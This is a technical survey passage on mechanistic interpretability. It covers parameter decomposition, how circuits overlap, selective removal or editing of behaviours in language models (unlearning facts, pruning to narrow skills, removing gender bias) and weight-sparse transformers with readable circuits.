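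Nobody can test every combination of thousands of subcomponents, and random samples can miss the harmful ones. Suppose 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each move a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Ablating them by random amounts typically moves the logit by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only those pushing it down raises it by 50.

The same example shows how an adversary can be too strict, since each of these small effects may be harmless interference from superposition. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same ablation across a whole batch of text, so that it can't exploit the noise in a single prompt. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

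### From attributions to adversaries

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first method of this kind, dates from January 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered on an input, then ran the model with only the k highest-scoring parts. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) list three problems with it: each part takes as much memory as the whole model, the researcher has to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms an input needs, and the method recovered known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often poor estimates of the effect of ablation.

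Stochastic parameter decomposition, from June 2025, replaced the full-sized parts with smaller subcomponents. In the language model described below, a subcomponent of one of the largest matrices takes 3,840 numbers to specify, while a full-sized part would take about 28 million. The method also learns how causally important each subcomponent is and tests this by random ablation, whereas its predecessor used gradient estimates and a chosen k. It succeeded on two toy models where its predecessor had failed.

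Language models had problems that did not appear in the toy models. Ablations that did little harm on average could still do a great deal in the worst case, and some subcomponents combined unrelated computations. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the 2026 method, added the adversary and the frequency penalty to address these problems.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

The 2026 experiments used a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices but left out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. The model needed an average of 205 at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use.

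They measured how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it had the same error.

| Subcomponents switched on | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
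| Needed ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The small increases in error amount to a substantial drop in performance, since the model using only the needed subcomponents performs like one that has had only 12% of the training. It performs better when the other subcomponents are included at random strengths, so the supposedly unneeded ones still help.

The results against an adversary depend on how long it searches. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most 10.8. The decomposition therefore meets the third demand only against a weak adversary.

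The comparison with transcoders is also mixed. When each method was trained in its usual way, replacing all four MLP blocks with the decomposition increased prediction error less than replacing them with transcoders that had the same number of active units. But the decomposition is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each block's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, some increased the error less than the decomposition did, by about 0.23 compared with 0.42.

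Those transcoders were brittle, however. A transcoder in a later layer can read either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the original activations increased the error by 2.9 to 3.5 when they read the altered ones. The decomposition increased the error by 0.32 to 0.42 under every arrangement. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another rather than imitate each block.

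### Attention that spans several heads

Most circuit studies treat an attention head as one unit, but the subcomponents of this model's attention layers usually have weights in several heads. To decide where to attend, a head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Splitting the query and key matrices into subcomponents also splits the attention score. Leaving out an adjustment for the distance between tokens, head h's score from token t to token s is

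score_h(t, s) = Σ_{c,c′} (v_c · x_t)(u_c^h · u_{c′}^h)(v_{c′} · x_s)

where c runs over the query subcomponents, c′ runs over the key subcomponents, and u^h is the section of u that belongs to head h. Each pair makes its own contribution, and the same pair can contribute in several heads.

In the second layer, one such pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. The model needs both subcomponents on more than 96% of tokens. By the usual criterion, the layer has one previous-token head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. But ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. These heads seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, which may be why the model spreads this computation across several heads.

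The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. This pair directs attention to boundaries at short range in some heads and long range in another. In a third, more selective behaviour, a query subcomponent for words like "is" and "seems" pairs with key subcomponents for "it" and "there", mainly in two heads. This pairing is imperfect and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

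A circuit whose nodes are attention heads would describe this layer badly, because it would split the previous-token behaviour among several heads, each of which also contains parts of other behaviours.

### Six subcomponents or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. The first search kept 150 subcomponents, requiring the prediction to hold under random and adversarial ablation of all the others. The second kept six, requiring only that they produce the prediction by themselves. The researchers then measured the probability of "her" while treating the remaining subcomponents in different ways.

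| Subcomponents kept | Rest removed | Rest at random strengths | Rest set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six form two paths. One uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it. The six also produce "her" after "The lady lost", so they would make an excellent circuit by the standards of most circuit research. But on their own they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out the computations that favour other words.

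Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects much of the research that finds circuits without an adversary. The circuits differ in size partly because the search that found six subcomponents used a penalty on causal importance about 11 times as large. In a second example, closing an angle bracket, the penalties differed only by a factor of two, and the searches kept 158 and 14 subcomponents. A small circuit can also fail against an adversary without being false. The six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the two strongest paths in the larger graph, so they identify an important part of the computation but not all of it.

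The larger graph's score of 0.443 shows that it is incomplete too, and the researchers didn't try to interpret all 150 subcomponents. Its edges are gradient estimates of how strongly one subcomponent influences another. They show where information flows but can't be used to calculate the model's output.

### Are these the model's own mechanisms?

Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet all four demands strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but note that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. The method assumes that they do, and that a network doesn't use all of them on every input. Its penalties push causal importances down whether or not the second assumption is true. The model performs worse when only the needed subcomponents remain, which could mean that the method is imperfect or that the model is less modular than the method assumes.

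The simplicity penalty also affects what counts as one part. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits in groups of eight, where the circuits in each group can merge into a single subcomponent. Of the losses, only the frequency penalty penalizes this merging. The researchers arrived at its exact form largely by trial and error, and they say that they lack a general measure of how simple a computation is. Even with the penalty, one subcomponent on the path from "princess" to "her" responds both to text about women and to unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones.

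Separate runs don't find the same subcomponents. When the researchers changed only the random seed and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.52 for the reading directions, where 1 means identical. Before training, both were about 0.13. Transcoders with their usual training were more consistent, at 0.81 for the per-layer kind and 0.61 for the cross-layer kind. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, it would be misleading to speak of *the* mechanisms of the model, as it can be to speak of *the* circuit for a task.

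This inconsistency also weakens one argument that the method avoids feature splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 57% of features for per-layer transcoders. But subcomponents from different runs often have no close match at all, which could also keep that figure low. The number of subcomponents in use is better evidence. When the researchers varied the number available eightfold, the number in use, excluding the rarest, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

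A full mechanism may span several matrices, so someone still has to group the subcomponents. The 2026 paper does this by looking for the shortest description of which groups the model needs on each token. For two subcomponents that the model needs equally often, it favours merging them if

α < (q / (1 − q)) · log₂(k) / 2

where q is the share of one's uses in which the model also needs the other, k is the number of groups, and α is a setting that the researcher chooses. With 10,000 groups, the threshold is about 27 when q is 0.8 and about 7 when q is 0.5. Setting α to 10 would merge the first pair but not the second, and setting it to 30 would merge neither. The procedure also considers only subcomponents that the model needs at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose query and key parts act at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the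 groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

The network that assigns causal importance is a further complication because its listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Ablation can check the importance values it assigns, but the computation required could become a problem for larger models. So far, the evidence from language models comes mainly from one small model and a handful of behaviours, and the method's developers ran the tests.

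### Describing a task

In these terms, a task is a set of prompts, and we describe it by listing the subcomponents the model needs at each position in each prompt. For IOI, one could compare the subcomponents needed when the indirect object comes first with those needed when it comes second, without deciding beforehand whether the two orders belong to one task.

The graph for predicting "his" in "The prince lost his crown" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same position in the graph for "her", an overlap of 0.44. The shared subcomponents include the path that detects the verb, but not the one that carries the information that "princess" is female. An overlap between heads would show that the prompts have something in common, without showing which of a head's functions they share.

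Ablation also depends less on the experimenter's choices. Removing a piece of the weights doesn't require a corrupted prompt or an average activation as a replacement, so general-purpose machinery can't be missed just because it behaves the same way on the original and corrupted prompts. In the bracket example, one subcomponent in the last attention layer seems mainly to set the typical size of the activations. Ablating it nearly destroyed the prediction, while ablating the other output subcomponents from that layer in the graph lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498.

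To reduce the hundreds of subcomponents active on a prompt to 150, Bushnaq and colleagues still had to choose which single word to explain, how heavily to penalise extra subcomponents and how strong an adversary to use. But these choices only select from parts that already exist, while a search for a per-task circuit uses the task to define the part itself. Each subcomponent is also a piece of the model's weights, so researchers can edit it directly, as Bushnaq and colleagues did to change the model's emoticon predictions.

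## Can one behaviour be removed without touching others?

Editing part of a model's weights is only useful if the edit changes what the researcher intended and little else. A circuit can explain a behaviour well and still be a poor guide to removing it, even though dividing a model into circuits ought to make such selective edits possible.

### How to judge a removal

Judging a removal takes three measurements:

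- Target loss is how far performance on the unwanted behaviour falls, including when someone asks for it in a different way.
- Collateral damage is how far performance on everything else falls.
- Recovery is how much of the lost performance returns after a little retraining.

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions on a topic correctly before the removal, 10% after it, and 60% after brief retraining. The target loss is 85 percentage points, and the recovery is (60 − 10) / (95 − 10), or 59%.

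A removal can do well on one or two of these measures without doing well on all of them. Deleting the whole model gives complete target loss. Training a model to refuse certain questions may give high target loss with little collateral damage, but the model still has the knowledge, and brief retraining may bring the answers back. Recovery matters because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it. It also shows whether the removal destroyed the mechanism behind a behaviour or only disconnected it.

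Retraining a model on deleted facts is a poor test of recovery, because it would teach those facts even to a model that had never known them. Researchers can instead retrain on half of the deleted facts and test on the other half. For a skill, they can limit the retraining to an amount too small to teach the skill from scratch. Collateral damage can't be measured completely, because nobody can test everything a language model does.

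### Why deleting the circuit can be a mistake

A circuit that performs a task by itself must contain a complete path from input to output, including the parts that process the sentence and those that produce the answer. Breaking the path at one point stops the task if no other path does the same job. The best point to break it is where other behaviours depend on it least.

In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found 25 heads that are important for both IOI and Colored Objects. Deleting the whole IOI circuit would remove most of the Colored Objects circuit too. Someone who wanted to stop only IOI should start with the few important heads that Colored Objects doesn't use. The usual search can't identify them because it uses prompts from only one task and so can't show what else each head does. In Li and Subramani's ablations, removing the components found for one task often harmed other tasks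 just as much.

A circuit can also be too small for deleting it to remove the behaviour. The behaviour will survive if another path can do the task or if backup heads take over after the deletion.

Even when removing one link is enough to remove a behaviour, an unintended behaviour can replace it, because the model still has to output something. Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the subcomponent that contributes most directly to predicting "her" after "The princess lost", and the full model's top prediction changed to "his". They suspect that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them, so removing the information that a princess is female exposes the default.

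### Heads, directions and pieces of weight

The amount of collateral damage depends on the kind of unit a researcher removes. Consider a direction in the model's activations, represented by a vector u of length 1. Removing it from an activation x gives

x′ = x − (u · x)u

Suppose another feature has direction v, also of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between u and v is c. The removal turns v into v − cu, which has squared length 1 − c². The feature therefore loses 1% of its squared length when c is 0.1 and 25% when c is 0.5.

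In a space with d dimensions, the squared cosines between a feature's direction v and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random direction therefore has an average squared cosine of 1/d with v, and removing n random perpendicular directions reduces v's squared length by about n/d. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so removing ten random directions reduces an unrelated feature's squared length by about 1.3%.

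Deleting whole heads damages other tasks much more than removing individual directions. In the earlier example of two unrelated tasks with 40 features each, scattered at random over GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the first task's circuit contains about 35 heads. Deleting them destroys about 24% of the second task's features, or roughly ten of the 40. If we instead remove only the first task's 40 directions, each from the head that holds it, the loss is much smaller. A head's output has 64 dimensions, so each removal takes away about 1/64 of the squared length of the other features in that head. Averaged over all the heads, the second task's features lose 40 / (144 × 64), or about 0.4%, of their squared length, which is less than a fiftieth of the loss from deleting the heads.

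Removing a piece of the weights can be even more selective. Removing a subcomponent with reading direction v and writing direction u changes nothing on inputs with no component along v. It also preserves what other parts of the model write along u, whereas removing the direction u from the residual stream would delete that too.

This arithmetic underestimates the damage because a model's features don't point in random directions. The directions for "woman" and "princess" are probably similar, so removing one would damage the other. Squared length is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a small change can sometimes alter the result of a later computation and a large one can have no effect. And if two behaviours use the same feature, the cosine is 1 and both lose it completely. For example, even precisely removing the "6 + 9" feature that Lindsey and colleagues found would affect citations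 as well as sums.

Switching off a feature in a sparse autoencoder is also different from removing its direction. Because of absorption, the feature for "short" can contain part of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "starts with S" feature would leave that part in place.

### Keeping one skill and dropping another

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested removal on small networks whose skills they controlled. The input is a string of control bits and task bits, and each control bit has its own three task bits. When one control bit is on, the network must output whether that bit's three task bits contain an odd number of 1s. When several are on, it must do the same for all their task bits combined.

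The networks learned six simple skills, one for each control bit, and two composite skills. One composite skill combined control bits 0, 1 and 2, and the other combined 3, 4 and 5. The two composite skills use different task bits, so a network could in principle keep them in separate neurons.

A composite skill is very hard to learn without the simple skills it builds on. In one setup with four sets of four task bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill when their training included the simple ones, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite skill learned it within two billion examples. So if a composite skill returns after brief retraining on that skill alone, the network must have kept some of the machinery for it.

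The researchers tried to keep the first composite skill and remove the second. They ablated each hidden neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the network's error on the first skill, and then deleted neurons, starting with the least important. Accuracy on the first skill soon fell, but 1,000 steps of retraining restored it even after much heavier pruning.

However, even when Michaud and colleagues pruned as heavily as possible while keeping the wanted skill, they could often recover some performance on the unwanted one. Neurons they had kept for the wanted skill evidently held parts of the unwanted one too.

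The random seed used in training strongly affected how entangled the skills were. In some networks, pruning for one skill removed the other, and retraining didn't restore it. The tasks were the same in every case, so the definitions of two skills aren't enough to predict whether a network will store them separately.

Michaud and colleagues then tried rearranging the network before pruning it. They trained it for another 10,000 steps on the wanted skill while adding a group-sparsity penalty to the loss:

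R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, along with its bias. The penalty pushes a group towards zero with the same force however small the group already is, so neurons that contribute little to the wanted skill tend to disappear, and the skill ends up in fewer neurons. An ordinary penalty on squared weights pushes less as the weights shrink, so it rarely removes a neuron entirely.

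After this training, the researchers could prune more heavily without losing the wanted skill. They couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning, apparently because the training had removed it before pruning began. The removal succeeded, but it worked by reorganising the network rather than by finding a circuit that was already separate.

#### Pruning a language model down to Python

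The same study tested ways to turn Llama-3.2-1B into a smaller model that specialises in predicting Python code. Deleting MLP neurons quickly increased the model's error, but a little retraining on Python reversed most of the increase. The group-sparsity penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly reduced its performance, and pruning and retraining without the penalty seemed more efficient overall.

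For a given final size and amount of training data, pruning produced a better Python model than training a small one from scratch. Pruning also did better than distillation, in which a small model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one, here Llama-3.1-8B. It had a similar advantage when the researchers made a small classifier for handwritten even digits.

After a moderate amount of retraining, deleting random neurons worked about as well as deleting the ones that scored as least important for Python. If the model had separate Python neurons and the scores had identified them, keeping those neurons should have worked better than keeping a random set. The pruning therefore doesn't show that the researchers had located the model's Python circuit.

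Michaud and colleagues didn't test the pruned models outside Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models lost other abilities. Python is also a hard skill to isolate because code contains English comments, arithmetic and descriptive names. The researchers add that their pruning strategy was simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

### Locating a fact doesn't show where to change it

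Research on editing facts had already raised doubts about using a fact's location in the model to decide where to edit. Much of this research located facts by causal tracing. For example, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original values at one token in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry information about the fact.

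Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether these layers are also the best to edit. They used ROME, a method that changes one MLP matrix, to replace each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew with a false one. They repeated the edit at different layers and compared its success with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

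Those percentages exaggerate the result somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Across these combinations, the layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

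Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The same caution applies to circuits validated by intervention.

Hase and colleagues measured whether edits carried over to paraphrases and whether they changed similar facts. They didn't test whether the original facts could be recovered. If an edit only overrides a fact, the original may still be in the model, where retraining could restore it.

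### Editing the lookup instead of the answer

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that some kinds of localisation are more useful than others. When a model outputs the sport an athlete plays, MLP layers first add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete's name. Later attention heads and MLP blocks then extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing and the ACDC algorithm, tend to rank these later components higher. Editing them may stop the model from answering when the question is asked one way, without removing the fact.

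To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the MLP layers over which the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport, while training the model to preserve other facts and keep predicting ordinary text. For comparison, they edited the whole model, or the same number of weights in places chosen by causal tracing or at random. They ran these experiments on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

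Editing the lookup layers did better on all three measures, though not by the same margin:

- Target loss: when the question was multiple choice, which the edits hadn't trained on, models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport far more often. The other methods trailed by more than 40 percentage points.
- Collateral damage: on a second dataset with many kinds of facts, edits in other places changed slightly more of the similar facts that should have stayed the same.
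- Recovery: retraining on half of the athletes restored up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

After the edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. Edits to the lookup layers removed much more of this information. This comparison is less independent than the retraining test, because Guo and colleagues had used similar probes to choose the lookup layers.

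The recovery result comes from only one task. When they changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half the players naturally taught the model about the rest. On the second dataset, the model recovered almost nothing, whichever layers they had edited. The lookup layers probably also serve many other facts, and the extra training to preserve those facts may have protected them as much as the choice of layers did.

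Even so, the results fit the idea of breaking a path at the right point. Many questions can draw on the same stored association, so removing it affects all of them. Blocking extraction leaves other ways to retrieve the association. To find the better point, Guo and colleagues needed to know what each stage of the circuit does, not only which parts affect the answer.

In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) selected half of GPT-2's individual weights as the circuit for a task. They fine-tuned either the circuit or the remaining half to change facts, for example from "A British Shorthair is a kind of cat" to "a kind of dog". The circuit was harder to change than the remaining half, which might seem to suggest that researchers should avoid editing circuits altogether, but the full model, which includes the circuit, was the easiest to change.

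But when Ge and colleagues edited either the circuit or the remainder, they kept the other half's weights at zero. The remainder already performed worse on the original facts than the circuit did, which could explain why it learned new ones more easily. The same pattern appeared with a circuit for a grammar task, so these circuits may simply contain weights useful for many purposes. The experiment doesn't show which weights to edit in an intact model.

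### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Removing information that a task doesn't need has worked better. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could label every training example correctly using gender alone.

They found the features each classifier relied on, looked at the text that activated them, and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. These were 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia-70M classifier and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma 2 2B classifier. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means gender no longer predicted the answer.

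| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Chosen features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Chosen features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |

With retraining, the classifiers were as accurate as ones trained on balanced data with correct labels. Switching off the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the result depended on which features were switched off.

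The neuron comparison shows the drawback of coarser units. Marks and colleagues selected the neurons using labelled, balanced data, which the people choosing features didn't have. Removing them still worked poorly because the neurons most responsible for gender also helped identify professions.

The retraining was a limited test of recovery. The classifiers hardly returned to using gender, even though the retraining used the original one-sided data, which rewarded doing so. However, the researchers retrained only the final linear classifier and kept the features switched off throughout. Retraining the language model itself might have allowed it to represent gender in another way.

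They also measured damage only on the profession task. Someone removing gender from a general language model would need to check that it could still choose the right pronouns, which often depend on gender.

### Groups of features that activate together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of removals in Gemma 2 2B. They linked autoencoder features in neighbouring layers if their activations across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9, then discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining features formed connected groups, or modules, such as one for China and one for capital cities.

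Removing a module changed the answer in a sensible way. The model originally gave "Beijing" a 97% probability as the capital of China. Without the China module, its top answer was "Madrid", followed by other capitals. Without the capital-city module, it favoured words such as "the" and "China".

Deng and colleagues also measured how accurately the model answered other questions after removing modules from each of three tasks. Within a task, they tested only questions that the removed module wasn't supposed to affect. The model had answered every question correctly before the removals.

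| Modules removed | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Removing the country modules had little effect on other tasks. Removing a translation module mainly affected other translations, perhaps because French, Spanish and German use some of the same features. Removing the verb modules, which handle changes such as "break" to "broke", reduced accuracy on all tasks, so they must include features that do more than change verbs.

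The verb modules were also harder to swap. When Deng and colleagues switched off one module and strengthened another from the same task, such as replacing China with Nigeria, the model gave the expected answer in 96% of cases for countries but only 48% for verbs. They suggest that a rule for past tenses may apply too broadly to have a small module of its own.

The method discards features that are active in many contexts, which makes clean removal more likely. When the researchers ablated those features in early experiments, the model's output became incoherent. They also chose the final modules partly by checking which ones had the desired effects. They used only a few countries, words and verbs, and didn't test recovery.

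### Editing emoticons by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues used their decomposition of a four-layer model to change the emoticons it writes. One subcomponent in the third layer responds to a colon or similar symbol when the symbol begins an emoticon, but hardly responds to it elsewhere. They kept the subcomponent's reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that strongly promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

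This illustrates the advantage of working with weights. The edit could target colons in emoticons without changing every colon, because the subcomponent already distinguished those colons from others.

The researchers compared their hand edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They measured unwanted changes both in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and in text generally. With ten training examples, LoRA caused less disruption than the edit near emoticons but more in general. With 947 examples, LoRA caused less disruption on both measures, although the hand edit was easier to understand.

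Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for predicting them. The edit also redirected a behaviour instead of removing it. At least five other subcomponents in the same matrix respond to emoticons, so deleting one might not have stopped the model from producing them.

In the angle-bracket example, ablating one of two important MLP subcomponents lowered the closing bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158 or 0.243, depending on the subcomponent, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so the ablation impaired its choice of symbol but not its prediction that something needed closing. This test covered a single prompt and didn't measure whether predictions on other text got worse.

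### Which behaviours look removable?

The best candidates for removal are behaviours that depend on a specific piece of information, such as an athlete's sport, facts about China, or a person's gender when only their profession matters. The model can still do the rest of its computation with different information or none. After losing the China module, for example, it could still name capitals.

A general operation, such as copying a name, adding two numbers or forming the past tense, is much harder to remove without side effects because it contributes to many behaviours. Removing features or parts of the weights instead of whole attention heads can avoid damaging unrelated functions that share a head, but it can't help when the model uses the same operation for wanted and unwanted behaviours.

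Many dangerous abilities probably combine general skills with specialised knowledge. Writing malware, for instance, requires ordinary programming and some knowledge specific to malware. Removing only that knowledge might make the model less dangerous while leaving it useful for programming, but removing the whole malware circuit would damage its programming too. If the ability comes mainly from combining ordinary skills in a particular way, there may be little specialised knowledge to remove.

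Michaud and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. If a model's general ability comes from many task-specific circuits, it should be possible to transfer the relevant ones to a narrower model. If it comes from a single algorithm, a narrow model may be unable to match a general one even in its own field.

The studies with favourable results also mostly skipped the hardest test, which is whether the behaviour returns when the edited network is retrained. Marks and colleagues retrained only a linear classifier, while Deng and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test recovery. Experiments that did retrain the edited network often found that supposedly removed knowledge or skills came back. For now, there is better evidence that researchers can suppress a narrow behaviour with little harm to others than that they can permanently remove it.

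Some behaviours may be hard to remove only because of how training happened to arrange them. In the bit-string networks, the same two skills could be separated with some random seeds but not with others. Gradient routing is a training method meant to control this by directing what a model learns about a chosen subject into parts that researchers can later delete.

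## Can a model be trained to give each task its own circuit?

Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text well and doesn't penalise it for using one attention head for ten unrelated purposes. Much of the overlap between circuits in GPT-2 or Llama may therefore come from how the models were trained rather than from the tasks themselves. Researchers have tried to reduce this overlap by limiting the number of connections in a model and by controlling which parts of it learn from which text.

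### Training with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while holding nearly all of their weights at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many computations. Unlike the group-sparsity training of Michaud and colleagues, this method doesn't favour any particular skill.

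They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they learned a mask, a list of yes-or-no values that determines which nodes to keep. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel within an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. As in Chen and colleagues' search for alternative IOI circuits, gradient descent adjusts the mask to reduce both the error on the task and the size of the circuit. They mean-ablated every node the mask excluded, replacing its value with its average over the training text.

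At any given task error, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary weights) that predicted text equally well. The main measure of size was the number of edges, which favours sparse models because nearly every pair of neighbouring nodes in a dense model has an edge.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
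2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string.
3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full, unablated model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the mask could not have been fitted to the new prompts.

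Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full matrices. For a fixed total number of weights, greater sparsity makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model improves both circuit size and predictions, but Gao and colleagues haven't been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the dense model preferred.

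Small circuits can still overlap, so their size doesn't show that each task has its own. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 probably serve other behaviours, and some of these nodes respond to other things in ordinary code. For more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

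### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment on models trained on children's stories and posted the results on LessWrong. It counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks, choosing a pronoun and a simplified version of IOI. The difference was less clear on a third task, telling questions from statements. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four further tests suggested that they often didn't describe what the model was doing.

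One experiment used a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when Leo went to the shop," the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the task with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real pronoun task needed about ten nodes.

Another test compared attention in the full model and the circuit. When the full model chose a pronoun, one head attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the answer was correct only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on every word except names. The circuit had therefore left out the step of finding the name.

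A node could also have different meanings in the pruned and full models. In the pruned model, one node activated on questions and suppressed the question mark, but in the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

The last test was whether the circuits worked on new kinds of prompts. In the simplified IOI task, the model chooses "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model didn't rely on this shortcut, since it was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 found a circuit with low enough error, and many of these circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong.

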